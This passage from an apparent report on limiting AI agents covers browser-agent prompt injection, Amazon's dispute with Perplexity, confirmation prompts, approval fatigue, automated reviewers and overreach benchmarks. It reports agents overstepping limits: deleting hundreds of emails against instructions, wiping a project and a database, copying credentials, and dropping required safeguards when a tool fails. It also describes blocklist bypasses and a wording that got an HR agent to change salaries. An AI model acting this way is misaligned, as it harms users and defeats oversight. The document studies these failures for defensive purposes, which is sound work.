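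Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Willison directly. Its closest reply came in November 2025, when it wrote that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. It still opened the extension to all Max subscribers, and later to every paying subscriber, citing its improved defences. Both agree that the protection is imperfect, but they disagree about whether people should use the agent anyway.

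The newer results resolve much of Willison's complaint about the rate, but they fall short of the complete reliability he demands. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Demanding complete reliability is reasonable if one successful attack can empty a bank account, but it seems too strict if the worst result is losing a folder of emails that can be recovered. How much reliability an agent needs depends on what it can reach, so site blocks can make an imperfect model acceptable for some work.

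Willison's doubt about users is harder to answer. When Anthropic stopped blocking financial sites and began asking users about them instead, it relied more on the kind of decision he thinks users make badly.

### OpenAI's and Google's approaches

OpenAI's October 2025 launch announcement for its browser, Atlas, described a different mix of restrictions. The agent could not download files, install extensions or run code in the browser. On certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, it would pause to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run the agent while logged out of their accounts. Logging out would have prevented the mailbox deletion, because the agent could not have opened the mailbox. It also protects accounts on sites that aren't on any blocklist, but the agent then can't do any task that requires an account.

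In December 2025, Google's Chrome security team described a design that limits the agent to sites related to the current task. The agent can read all of these sites but can click and type on only some of them. A part of the system that doesn't see untrusted pages decides whether to add a site, so text on a page can't directly influence that decision. The agent also asks before opening sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones. These restrictions should stop an instruction planted in a recipe from sending the agent to the user's email. If the task is to tidy the inbox, however, the agent must be allowed to act in the mailbox, where an email like the one in Anthropic's test could still reach it.

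### Amazon's attempt to block Perplexity

A website can also try to block agents itself. Amazon has tried to block Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can shop for its user. In its complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours.

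Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The injunction seems never to have taken effect, because the appeals court paused it first, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

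On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but on the record before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under the federal hacking law. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

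The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled on this question before. The court's reasoning depends on how Comet works, so a court might rule differently on an agent that visits shops from its maker's own servers. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

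Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and it now relies on them. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The case was then back in the district court, and Amazon had no order blocking Comet.

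The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the sites Muse could use. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, so its reasons are at least partly commercial.

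A website can block an agent without the agreement of the agent's maker, and the user can't simply approve an exception. But the site has to recognise the agent, which is difficult when the agent uses the user's own browser and login. The maker can already tell from its software when the agent is acting. If an agent causes harm on a particular site, its maker can therefore block it there more easily than the site can, provided the maker is willing.

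## Asking the user to confirm an action

When Anthropic stopped blocking financial sites in its browser agent, it began asking the user instead. With a confirmation step like this, software holds an action until a person approves it. The agent keeps an ability it needs, so the user loses less than with a block. But the same harm can recur whenever someone approves the wrong request, and several studies suggest that people often do, especially when requests are frequent or hard to read.

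### What happens during the pause

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project, and the model proposes a command that deletes a folder.

1. The program checks the proposed call against its rules. A rule may cover a tool (every file edit), a place (anything outside the project folder) or the wording of a command.
2. If a rule requires approval, the program holds the command and shows it to the user. The user can typically allow it once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse.
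3. If the user allows it, the program runs the command and returns the result to the model.
4. If the user refuses, the program doesn't run the command and tells the model so. The model may then stop, ask what the user wants, or try something else.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before their built-in tools changed a project file, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the older default as asking before every file write and shell command. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283, so a second model checks the riskier actions and the user sees few requests.

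A refusal stops one command, but the user may have meant to stop more. If the user refuses a command that deletes a folder, the model could treat the refusal as a problem with how the command was written and propose another that deletes the same folder. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend letting users say whether they are refusing a single action or a whole approach. Auto mode partly addresses this problem. When the second model blocks an action, the program gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer path without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program brings in the user, or ends the run if it is unattended.

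### Telling an agent to confirm

Telling an agent to ask first is no substitute for a confirmation step, because the agent may not comply, as Summer Yue found in February 2026. Yue directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, according to Fortune (2026), and had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected her real one, the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that her messages ordering it to stop had no effect, and she ended up running to the computer it was on.

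LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, the step in which an agent's program summarises older text. The real inbox was much larger than the test one, so it probably filled the model's memory, and the summary probably left out the instruction. If so, weeks of success on the test inbox could not have revealed the problem, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

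Yue's instruction was only text in the model's context. A confirmation step is a rule in the program, so summarising the conversation doesn't remove it, and no email is deleted until the person confirms. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of file damage, leaks and related weaknesses. In 38 of them, the model ignored an instruction it still had. In 28, compaction had removed the instruction, so even a much better model couldn't have followed it.

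Her orders to stop had a similar weakness because they also went to the model. An emergency stop has to reach the program that runs the tool calls and work from wherever the user is. A working confirmation step makes a race to stop the agent less likely, but two hundred separate questions about two hundred emails would have tempted almost anyone to click through them. A single request with a readable list of the emails would have served her better.

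### Overreach in agents that ask and agents that don't

Agents that ask the user to confirm actions seem to overreach less. Qu and colleagues tested this in about 7,500 runs on OVEREAGER-BENCH (May 2026), a set of 500 harmless tasks, using four coding agents and six models. The table shows the share of runs with overreach for the three models they tested in all four agents.

| Coding agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
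|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. It also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, so its lower rate of overreach apparently didn't come from doing less.

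The products also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure what a confirmation step would achieve in a product such as Claude Code. Qu and colleagues ran the agents with their permission checks disabled, so the high rates describe what the agents attempt when nobody supervises them. The researchers also excluded OpenHands runs that timed out. If OpenHands tended to stall on the riskier tasks, its true rate could be higher than the one in the table.

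Wording alone can also make a large difference. On 76 selected pairs of tasks, leaving out a statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. On the full benchmark, where many other features of the tasks also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

These results suggest why asking might help. A question at the right moment prompts users to supply the missing statement when they can see what is at stake, but it helps only if they answer with some care.

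### What people approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people answer confirmation requests. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the participants' assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

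One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automated reviewer, a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Overreach approved when asked |
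|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for differences between actions and their order. The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

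The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left them to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. If these participants had answered requests as the first group did, their rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost the same share as requiring approval for each action, so their answers account for nearly all of the difference.

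Yan can't say why they approved more. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that anything the rules let through has already been checked. The participants were not following settled preferences. In 56 cases, a participant said before the simulation that the assistant should never take a particular action, then chose "ask" for its category and was later asked to approve that action. Participants approved it in 24 of those cases.

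The 53.9% figure understates how well the automated reviewer did. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so any that ran in that group ran because a participant approved them, which makes the participants the weak part of the design, at least in this study.

One objection is that an action is no longer overreach once the user approves it. Users who approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight may simply like the idea, and between 84% and 100% of participants in each group approved that call. The other approvals are harder to explain this way. Among participants whose rule was "ask", 59% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet and 74% let it read private messages, although no task called for either.

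Participants in the study earned $10 for about 11 minutes with an imaginary inbox and bank account, and people may guard their own more closely. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those recruited earlier. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an operator can't judge a confirmation step by whether users are happy with it.

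### Tired reviewers and unreadable requests

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many similar requests. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In their survey, 47.7% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real share is probably higher, since people tend to describe themselves generously.

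Fatigue also leads people to turn off confirmation requests. The user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of the 290, the agent had been acting with automatic approval. Some users had turned this on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

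In 31 reports, the request didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The request displays a dense shell script that checks whether the file exists, prepares an error message, makes the replacement and searches the file afterwards. Only someone fluent in shell commands could tell that the script changes a single word. The request also includes an option to allow the editing command without being asked again, although that command could just as easily overwrite other files. Short commands can be equally uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

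The reports can't show how often confirmation steps succeed, because a user who refuses a bad command usually has nothing to report. Anthropic has published figures on ordinary use of Claude Code. It first reported that users approved 93% of requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. But by June 2026, almost half of active terminal users had written rules that let shell commands run without a request. Nearly all of these users had allowed either every command or a general programming language, which in practice permits almost anything.

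Anthropic also measured attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers to work in a prepared coding environment. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6% refused. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so developers at work may do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

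### Handing the decision to a second model

Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had rejected. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the automated reviewer alone. For commands as obviously dangerous as these, adding a person who approves out of habit would have made almost no difference.

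Anthropic's data from real use also support this conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, however, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

The reviewer does much worse when danger depends on details outside the command. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a computing cluster where similarly named jobs belong to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the agent's unsafe actions.

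Part of the explanation is that auto mode didn't send every action to the reviewer. It let the agent edit files inside the project without review because developers can inspect and undo such edits later. But when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data, it often edited the file that recorded them, with the same effect. All 51 unsafe edits of this kind went through. Among the shell commands and other actions it did check, the reviewer still allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

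These figures don't contradict the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for overreach in real sessions, or the 11% in its test with dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, used a single model in simulated systems, and warn against applying their rate to everyday work. The difference shows that the reviewer is better at catching plainly dangerous commands, such as one that wipes a disk, than commands that are wrong only because of who owns the target. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results those calls return, which protects it from instructions planted in a file or web page. It may therefore never see the list showing who owns which job, and without that list, a command that cancels a colleague's job looks just like one that cancels the user's own.

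Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attacks in an outside evaluation succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no reviewer, so this test is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation.

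### Showing the effect

Human and automated reviewers both usually judge a command by its text, which may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a common instruction to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a settings file in the project, so a reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell whether it will remove just the files that the computer can regenerate or the source code and its history.

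Their system, CAPER, finds out by running the command first:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which is isolated from the network.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which outside addresses it tries to contact.
3. It reduces this record to a short report and gives the report to a model, along with the user's request.
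4. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 "safe twins" that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it wrongly blocked 1.0%, and harm fell to 7.8%. Asking the model to predict the effects from the code reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so many false alarms that a user would soon stop reading them.

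The reviewer here was a model, so the benefit for people is a reasonable inference. A shopkeeper who can't read shell commands can understand "deletes 214 files, including all source code". But the reader still needs judgment to use that information. When Wu and colleagues gave the same report to a weaker model, it raised far fewer false alarms but allowed more harm than it had without the report, 33.3% compared with 25.5%. A hurried person might likewise take a tidy report as reassurance.

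CAPER can't rehearse every action, because it can undo changes only inside its own workspace. A deletion on an outside service is final as soon as the service accepts it. At PocketOS, CAPER could have reported that a command had read a file containing a token and then tried to contact Railway, but not that the volume held a live database. Only Railway had that information, so a useful confirmation request would have had to include Railway's own description of the volume, with a statement that the deletion was permanent. A description from the agent would have been worse than none, because the agent was acting on the assumption that it was deleting something in staging.

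### When to ask, and whom

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is a strong reason to ask rarely. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and one of the last is dangerous. If the program asks about all 100, the user has perhaps a 5% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If it asks only about the ten that delete or send something, the user sees at most nine requests before the dangerous one, and the chance is nearer 17%. That is about three times higher with a tenth of the interruptions, but it is still a poor defence for anything that matters.

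Most of the reduction in confirmation requests can come from actions that the user can undo. YoloFS, a filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user reviews them together at the end. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to open something sensitive. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the damage remained in the staging area, where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. An email agent could similarly move messages to a folder and ask once, at the end of the week, before deleting them.

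Rules can also replace confirmation requests if they clearly determine whether an action is allowed. In Yan's simulation, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked every overreach action in that category and no necessary one, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Such a choice is difficult for broad categories, since a rule against all spending would also have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. Yan suggests that a program could notice repeated approvals, such as those for messages to the same person, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may come from fatigue. The suggestion is compatible with this warning if the rule stays narrow and the user confirms it separately, because a rule inferred from the approvals alone would make permanent any that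 the user gave out of fatigue.

Irreversible actions need a stronger check than another click from the same user. One option is to require a second person's approval, as Amazon did for production access. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch only about 25%. A second person helps much more if they see few requests, didn't ask for the work themselves, and have to say what the action will do before approving it.

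The other possibility is a hard block, which no approval within the session can lift. Auto mode has one for sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Some practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' interviews already work this way, preferring to carry out a deletion themselves when they agree it is necessary. This takes more effort than clicking "approve", which is useful because it separates a rare decision from routine ones.

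Anthropic's own test found that people miss most dangerous commands, but the company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers met those commands in the middle of routine work, whereas someone planning a change to a live database can set aside time, check the backups and read what the command will do.

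## Testing whether the narrower permissions hold

A block, a confirmation step or a separate database can look right in the settings and still leave the damaging action available. Suppose a company asked its agent to remove duplicates from one table, and the agent also deleted a second table that looked unused. The company has since moved the agent to a database account that can read and correct rows but can't delete anything. The agent now lists the duplicates and a person removes them. The company can test this change in five steps, on a copy of the system that holds no real data:

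1. Replay the incident from the same starting state.
2. Send the forbidden command directly, using the agent's own credentials.
3. List every other credential and service the agent can reach, and try the command through each.
4. Give the agent ordinary tasks that tempt it to exceed its permissions.
5. Repeat those tasks while a tool fails or a service refuses access.

### Replaying the incident

A faithful replay should change only the permissions and keep the original instructions, files, tool list, conversation history, and versions of the model and the program around it. Small omissions can hide the failure. Yue's email agent, for example, behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox but failed on a large one. A replay of the PocketOS deletion would need both the credential mismatch that led the agent to look for a fix and a harmless stand-in for the token it found.

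The company should run the replay with the old permissions first. If the agent doesn't delete the second table even when it is free to, then its not deleting the table under the new permissions is no evidence that the restriction works. A rare mistake will often fail to recur in the replays. If the agent makes it in one run out of 1,000, there is a 74% chance that it won't appear in any of 300 replays with the old permissions. The tester can make the mistake more likely to recur by starting each replay just before the deletion, with the earlier steps already in the conversation, so that the agent faces the same choice each time.

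### Trying the forbidden action directly

A successful replay doesn't prove that the permissions hold, because the agent may have declined to delete the table while still being able to. The same model might act differently after a rewording, a longer conversation or an update. The tester can check the permissions without the model by connecting to the database with the agent's credentials and sending the command to delete the table.

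ServiceNow, which makes software for companies' internal requests, found a gap of this kind in 2025 before it did real harm. Cross (2026) describes the case in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, drawing on an interview that Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine. In a security test, ServiceNow's own team got an agent built for routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. The agent had access to a function that could write to the pay database. It wasn't supposed to use that function, but nothing stopped it once the testers found the right wording.

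Routine questions about leave probably wouldn't have exposed this, since answering them doesn't involve changing anyone's pay. A direct attempt to change a test employee's salary would have exposed it without any persuasion. Cross doesn't give the testers' wording or the number of attempts they needed, so it is hard to judge how easily an ordinary employee could have done the same. Either way, the remedy is to let the agent read leave balances but not write to pay records.

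The tester also has to check why a command failed. "Permission denied" is the right error, while "table not found" may only mean that the tester mistyped the name. The same command should succeed from an administrator's account, and the agent's account should still be able to correct a row. The tester should then try other commands that would do the same harm. For example, the company's new account still allows the agent to overwrite every row with blanks.

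If the agent's software enforces the restriction, the tester has to send the forbidden command through that software, because the database behind it would accept the command. Reading the rules is a poor substitute for running commands against them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one on ShellSieve, a system that tests lists of forbidden shell commands. ShellSieve uses a language model to propose ways around the lists, then runs the proposals in an isolated environment. In a test of 1,709 lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Publicly posted lists may be worse than those a company maintains, but these rates are high enough that an operator should assume a list fails until a test shows otherwise.

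A test can also miss a flaw by starting too late. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the startup trust dialog, according to Rashidi, who checked the flaw against the US government's vulnerability database. A tester who began sending forbidden commands only after accepting the dialog would have missed this flaw, which Anthropic has since fixed.

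### Searching for other credentials

The new database account protects the second table only if the agent has no other way to reach it, such as a stray token like the one PocketOS's agent found. The tester should log in as the agent and check everything it can access, including old files, environment variables, saved logins, connected services and any helper agents it can start. For each credential found, the tester should note which service accepts it and what it permits, then try the forbidden command with it.

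The company will need to repeat this search, because agents copy credentials into new places. In one scenario from *SNARE*, a user asks for an old database to be moved to a new structure, reusing the existing configuration, and the folder contains a file with live credentials. Four coding agents opened the file and copied the credentials into the files they produced, although they could have referred to them by variable name. A later agent without access to the original file might still find a copy. After a batch of ordinary tasks, the tester should therefore search the results for secrets and replace any that have spread.

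### Tasks that tempt the agent

The tests so far cover what the agent can do, but the company also needs to know what the agent tries to do, because each attempt tests the restriction and may reveal a route that the tester overlooked. Published work on access control is little help here, since none of the access-control papers in Rashidi's review addresses harmless-looking actions that go beyond the task.

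*SNARE*, released in May 2026, presents an automated search for scenarios that lead a coding agent to overreach. It works as follows:

1. The program combines a kind of overreach (such as hoarding credentials), a form of permission, a long routine task and the files the task needs. The user may grant or refuse permission, openly or by implication, or may not mention it.
2. It discards duplicates and any scenario that can't tell a cautious agent from an overeager one. About 21,600 combinations shrink to 3,914 distinct scenarios, and then to 1,000.
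3. It runs the agent on ten scenarios at a time, favouring the combinations that have produced the most overreach so far.
4. Before each run, it adds one or two small pressures to the user's request or to the files.
5. Fixed rules, with no model acting as judge, then look for forbidden actions and for files that the agent added or deleted without being asked.

For step 3, the program pairs each of 24 kinds of overreach with each of five forms of permission, making 120 cells. Each cell has two counts, *α* for runs with overreach and *β* for clean runs, and both start at one. The program chooses which cells to test by Thompson sampling. Before each batch, it draws a random number for every cell from the Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution and picks the cells with the highest draws. The distribution's average is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and it gets narrower as runs accumulate. A cell with only two clean runs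 still has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high number and the program tests it again. To keep a kind of overreach that turns up often from using too many of an agent's 500 runs, each kind gets at least 15 runs and at most 30.

The researchers tested four agents with five models in 10,000 runs. The overall rate was 19.51%, but rates ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The program around the model accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the model for 21%, and the particular combination of the two for 23%. A company whose coding agent passes its tests should therefore test again if it moves the same model into a different agent.

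The baseline was the earlier benchmark by Qu and colleagues, which gives every agent the same fixed set of tasks. On the 12 pairings that the two studies share, the average rate rose from 9.76% to 22.07%, and it was higher in nine of the 12. The new scenarios and broader scoring rules probably explain more of this increase than the adaptive search does, because the rate didn't rise as the search learned and was 0.77 percentage points lower in the second half of the runs. Some model versions also differed between the studies.

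The two studies' results differ most for OpenHands. In the earlier benchmark, it was the most restrained of the four agents, overreaching in 1.1% of runs with Sonnet 4.6. In *SNARE*, it was the least restrained with every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its rate with Sonnet 4.6 was 42.8%. One possible reason is the rule that counts any unrequested file as overreach, even one the user would have accepted. If OpenHands tends to leave working files behind, this rule would greatly increase its measured rate. Whatever the reason, the reversal weakens the case that OpenHands's habit of asking first keeps it within bounds, and it is a reason not to choose an agent based on one benchmark.

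A company can't rely only on difficult tasks borrowed from others. Of 953 scenarios that the researchers tried on at least three pairings, only 26 produced overreach in 80% or more of those pairings, and 291 produced none. The 26 make a cheap first test, but the company then needs tasks built around its own incident, such as cleaning up a table beside another that looks abandoned. The requests should be as vague as real users' requests, because spelling out the authorised scope can suppress the overreach.

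The scoring rules are also limited to the agent's recorded commands and the files it leaves behind. They don't cover its effects on outside services, so they might miss a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The company should compare the database itself before and after each run. It should also record every attempt that the database refused, because if the agent never tried to delete the second table in 300 runs, those runs tested the agent's restraint but not the block.

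### When a tool fails or a service refuses

An agent with narrower permissions will be refused more often, and capable agents have sometimes found other routes when a restriction blocked them. A restriction that holds while everything works therefore also needs to be tested when something is broken.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when the part that breaks is a safeguard. In one task, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information, check that it has authorisation, and then upload the report. If the scanner is down, the agent may find another scanner or upload the report unscanned, and the user gets the upload either way.

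The researchers ran seven models on 12 such tasks, covering file changes, uploads and database queries, for a total of 756 runs. Even when every service worked, the agents took a sensitive action without the required protection in 33.5% of runs. When the researchers made the protective service fail, the share rose to 49.4%. In 16.5% of those runs, the agent dropped a protection after meeting a fault, compared with 3.6% when the faults were random, partly because random faults affected the protective step less often. Across both fault conditions, the agent still finished the job in 39 of the 50 runs where it dropped a protection after a fault, so a tester who checked only for finished work would have passed those 39 runs.

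Clearer error messages didn't reliably help. In a further 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues varied whether the protective service reported a failure, an incomplete result or an unknown one, and agents dropped the protection about equally often in each case. In 68 runs, the agent took an unprotected action after a tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did much worse with repeated failures, dropping protections in seven of 36 runs when the service could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Simulating a single fault is therefore not a demanding enough test.

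Their defence, ARGUS (November 2026), keeps the requirements outside the agent's plan, so that changing the plan doesn't remove them. It has three parts:

- A record of what each sensitive action requires and which requirements the agent has met. The evidence applies to particular content, so if the agent edits a report after scanning it, the scan no longer counts.
- A rehearsal of any new plan on an isolated copy. Copying a file before editing it preserves the original, while copying it afterwards doesn't, although both plans leave a file that looks like a backup.
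- A final check immediately before each real action, whichever tool the agent uses.

Ma and colleagues compared three set-ups over 864 runs with four models. The first had no defence. The second enforced the requirements and told the agent only that its action had been blocked. The third also enforced them, but told the agent which requirement was missing and how to meet it. Protection was lost 97 times without a defence and never in the 576 runs with enforcement.

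With the protective service failing, though, GPT-4o mini safely finished only 9 of 35 tasks when ARGUS just blocked it, compared with 21 of 33 when ARGUS also gave guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The gain for GPT-4o mini is uncertain because its confidence interval reaches zero, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve. The specific guidance seems to have contributed more to these gains than the rehearsals, since the agents carried out only 21 rehearsed plans in the whole experiment. An operator who narrows an agent's permissions should likewise tell it what it may do next, for example to list the duplicates and stop.

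The researchers note that a gate covering every sensitive action should produce a zero, and that this result isn't evidence of complete coverage in real use. ARGUS protects only actions that pass through it, so an agent could still use a forgotten token to get around it. Several of the models were also old by the end of 2026, so the failure rates without ARGUS may not apply to current ones. Testers can still use the method by deliberately switching off a safeguard, letting the agent continue, and comparing the finished task with the protections that should have applied.

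In a final experiment, Ma and colleagues scripted 112 actions that relied on authority which had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm since the session began. A version of ARGUS that checked current authorisation before each action rejected all 112, while one that kept the authorisation from the start of the session rejected none. After revoking a permission, the company should therefore try the forbidden command from a session that was already open, as well as from a new one.

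### What a clean set of tests can establish

Suppose the company completes 300 runs and the agent never damages the second table. As with repeated attacks on a browser agent, the chance of *n* clean independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the chance of failure in one run. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

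For 300 runs this gives 0.99%, and for 3,000 runs it gives 0.10%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure and might therefore think it was safe.

A limit of 1% means that 300 clean runs would be unlikely if the failure rate were any higher, though the actual rate may be lower. At a rate of 1%, an agent that does the job 1,000 times a month would damage about ten tables a month, so the company might reasonably want the 3,000 runs.

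These limits matter most where safety depends on the model's choices. A database that rejects a command because the account lacks the rights to run it will keep rejecting it until someone changes those rights or finds a flaw in the database. Trying the command once is therefore better evidence that the block works than hundreds of runs in which the agent never tries it. Those runs are more useful for finding routes that nobody thought to block.

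Independence is hard to achieve. If the 300 runs are ten repeats each of 30 tasks, and the task almost entirely determines the result, the company has learned little more than it would from 30 runs, for which the upper limit is about 10%. The ARGUS result has the same weakness. The protective service was set to fail in 288 of the 576 protected runs. If those 288 runs were independent, the limit would be near 1%, but they covered only 12 kinds of task, so the uncertainty about other tasks is greater.

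The calculation also applies only to runs like those in the test. A maker who chooses the runs will tend to pick situations that the fix was designed for, in tidy projects with standard settings, whereas users have old tokens, unusual variable names and conversations that last all day. A maker may also stop testing after a good batch or leave out runs that crashed. A search for trouble, like the one in *SNARE*, overstates the failure rate instead. A random sample of users' real tasks, replayed safely on copies, would come closer to the rate in ordinary use than either kind of test.

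Outsiders often test what the maker didn't. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, entrants had to break a coding agent's security through ordinary use, without relying on its permission-free modes. Rashidi reports that entrants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The makers of Claude Code and Codex already knew about some of the flaws in their products, but their own testing had evidently not kept all the flaws out.

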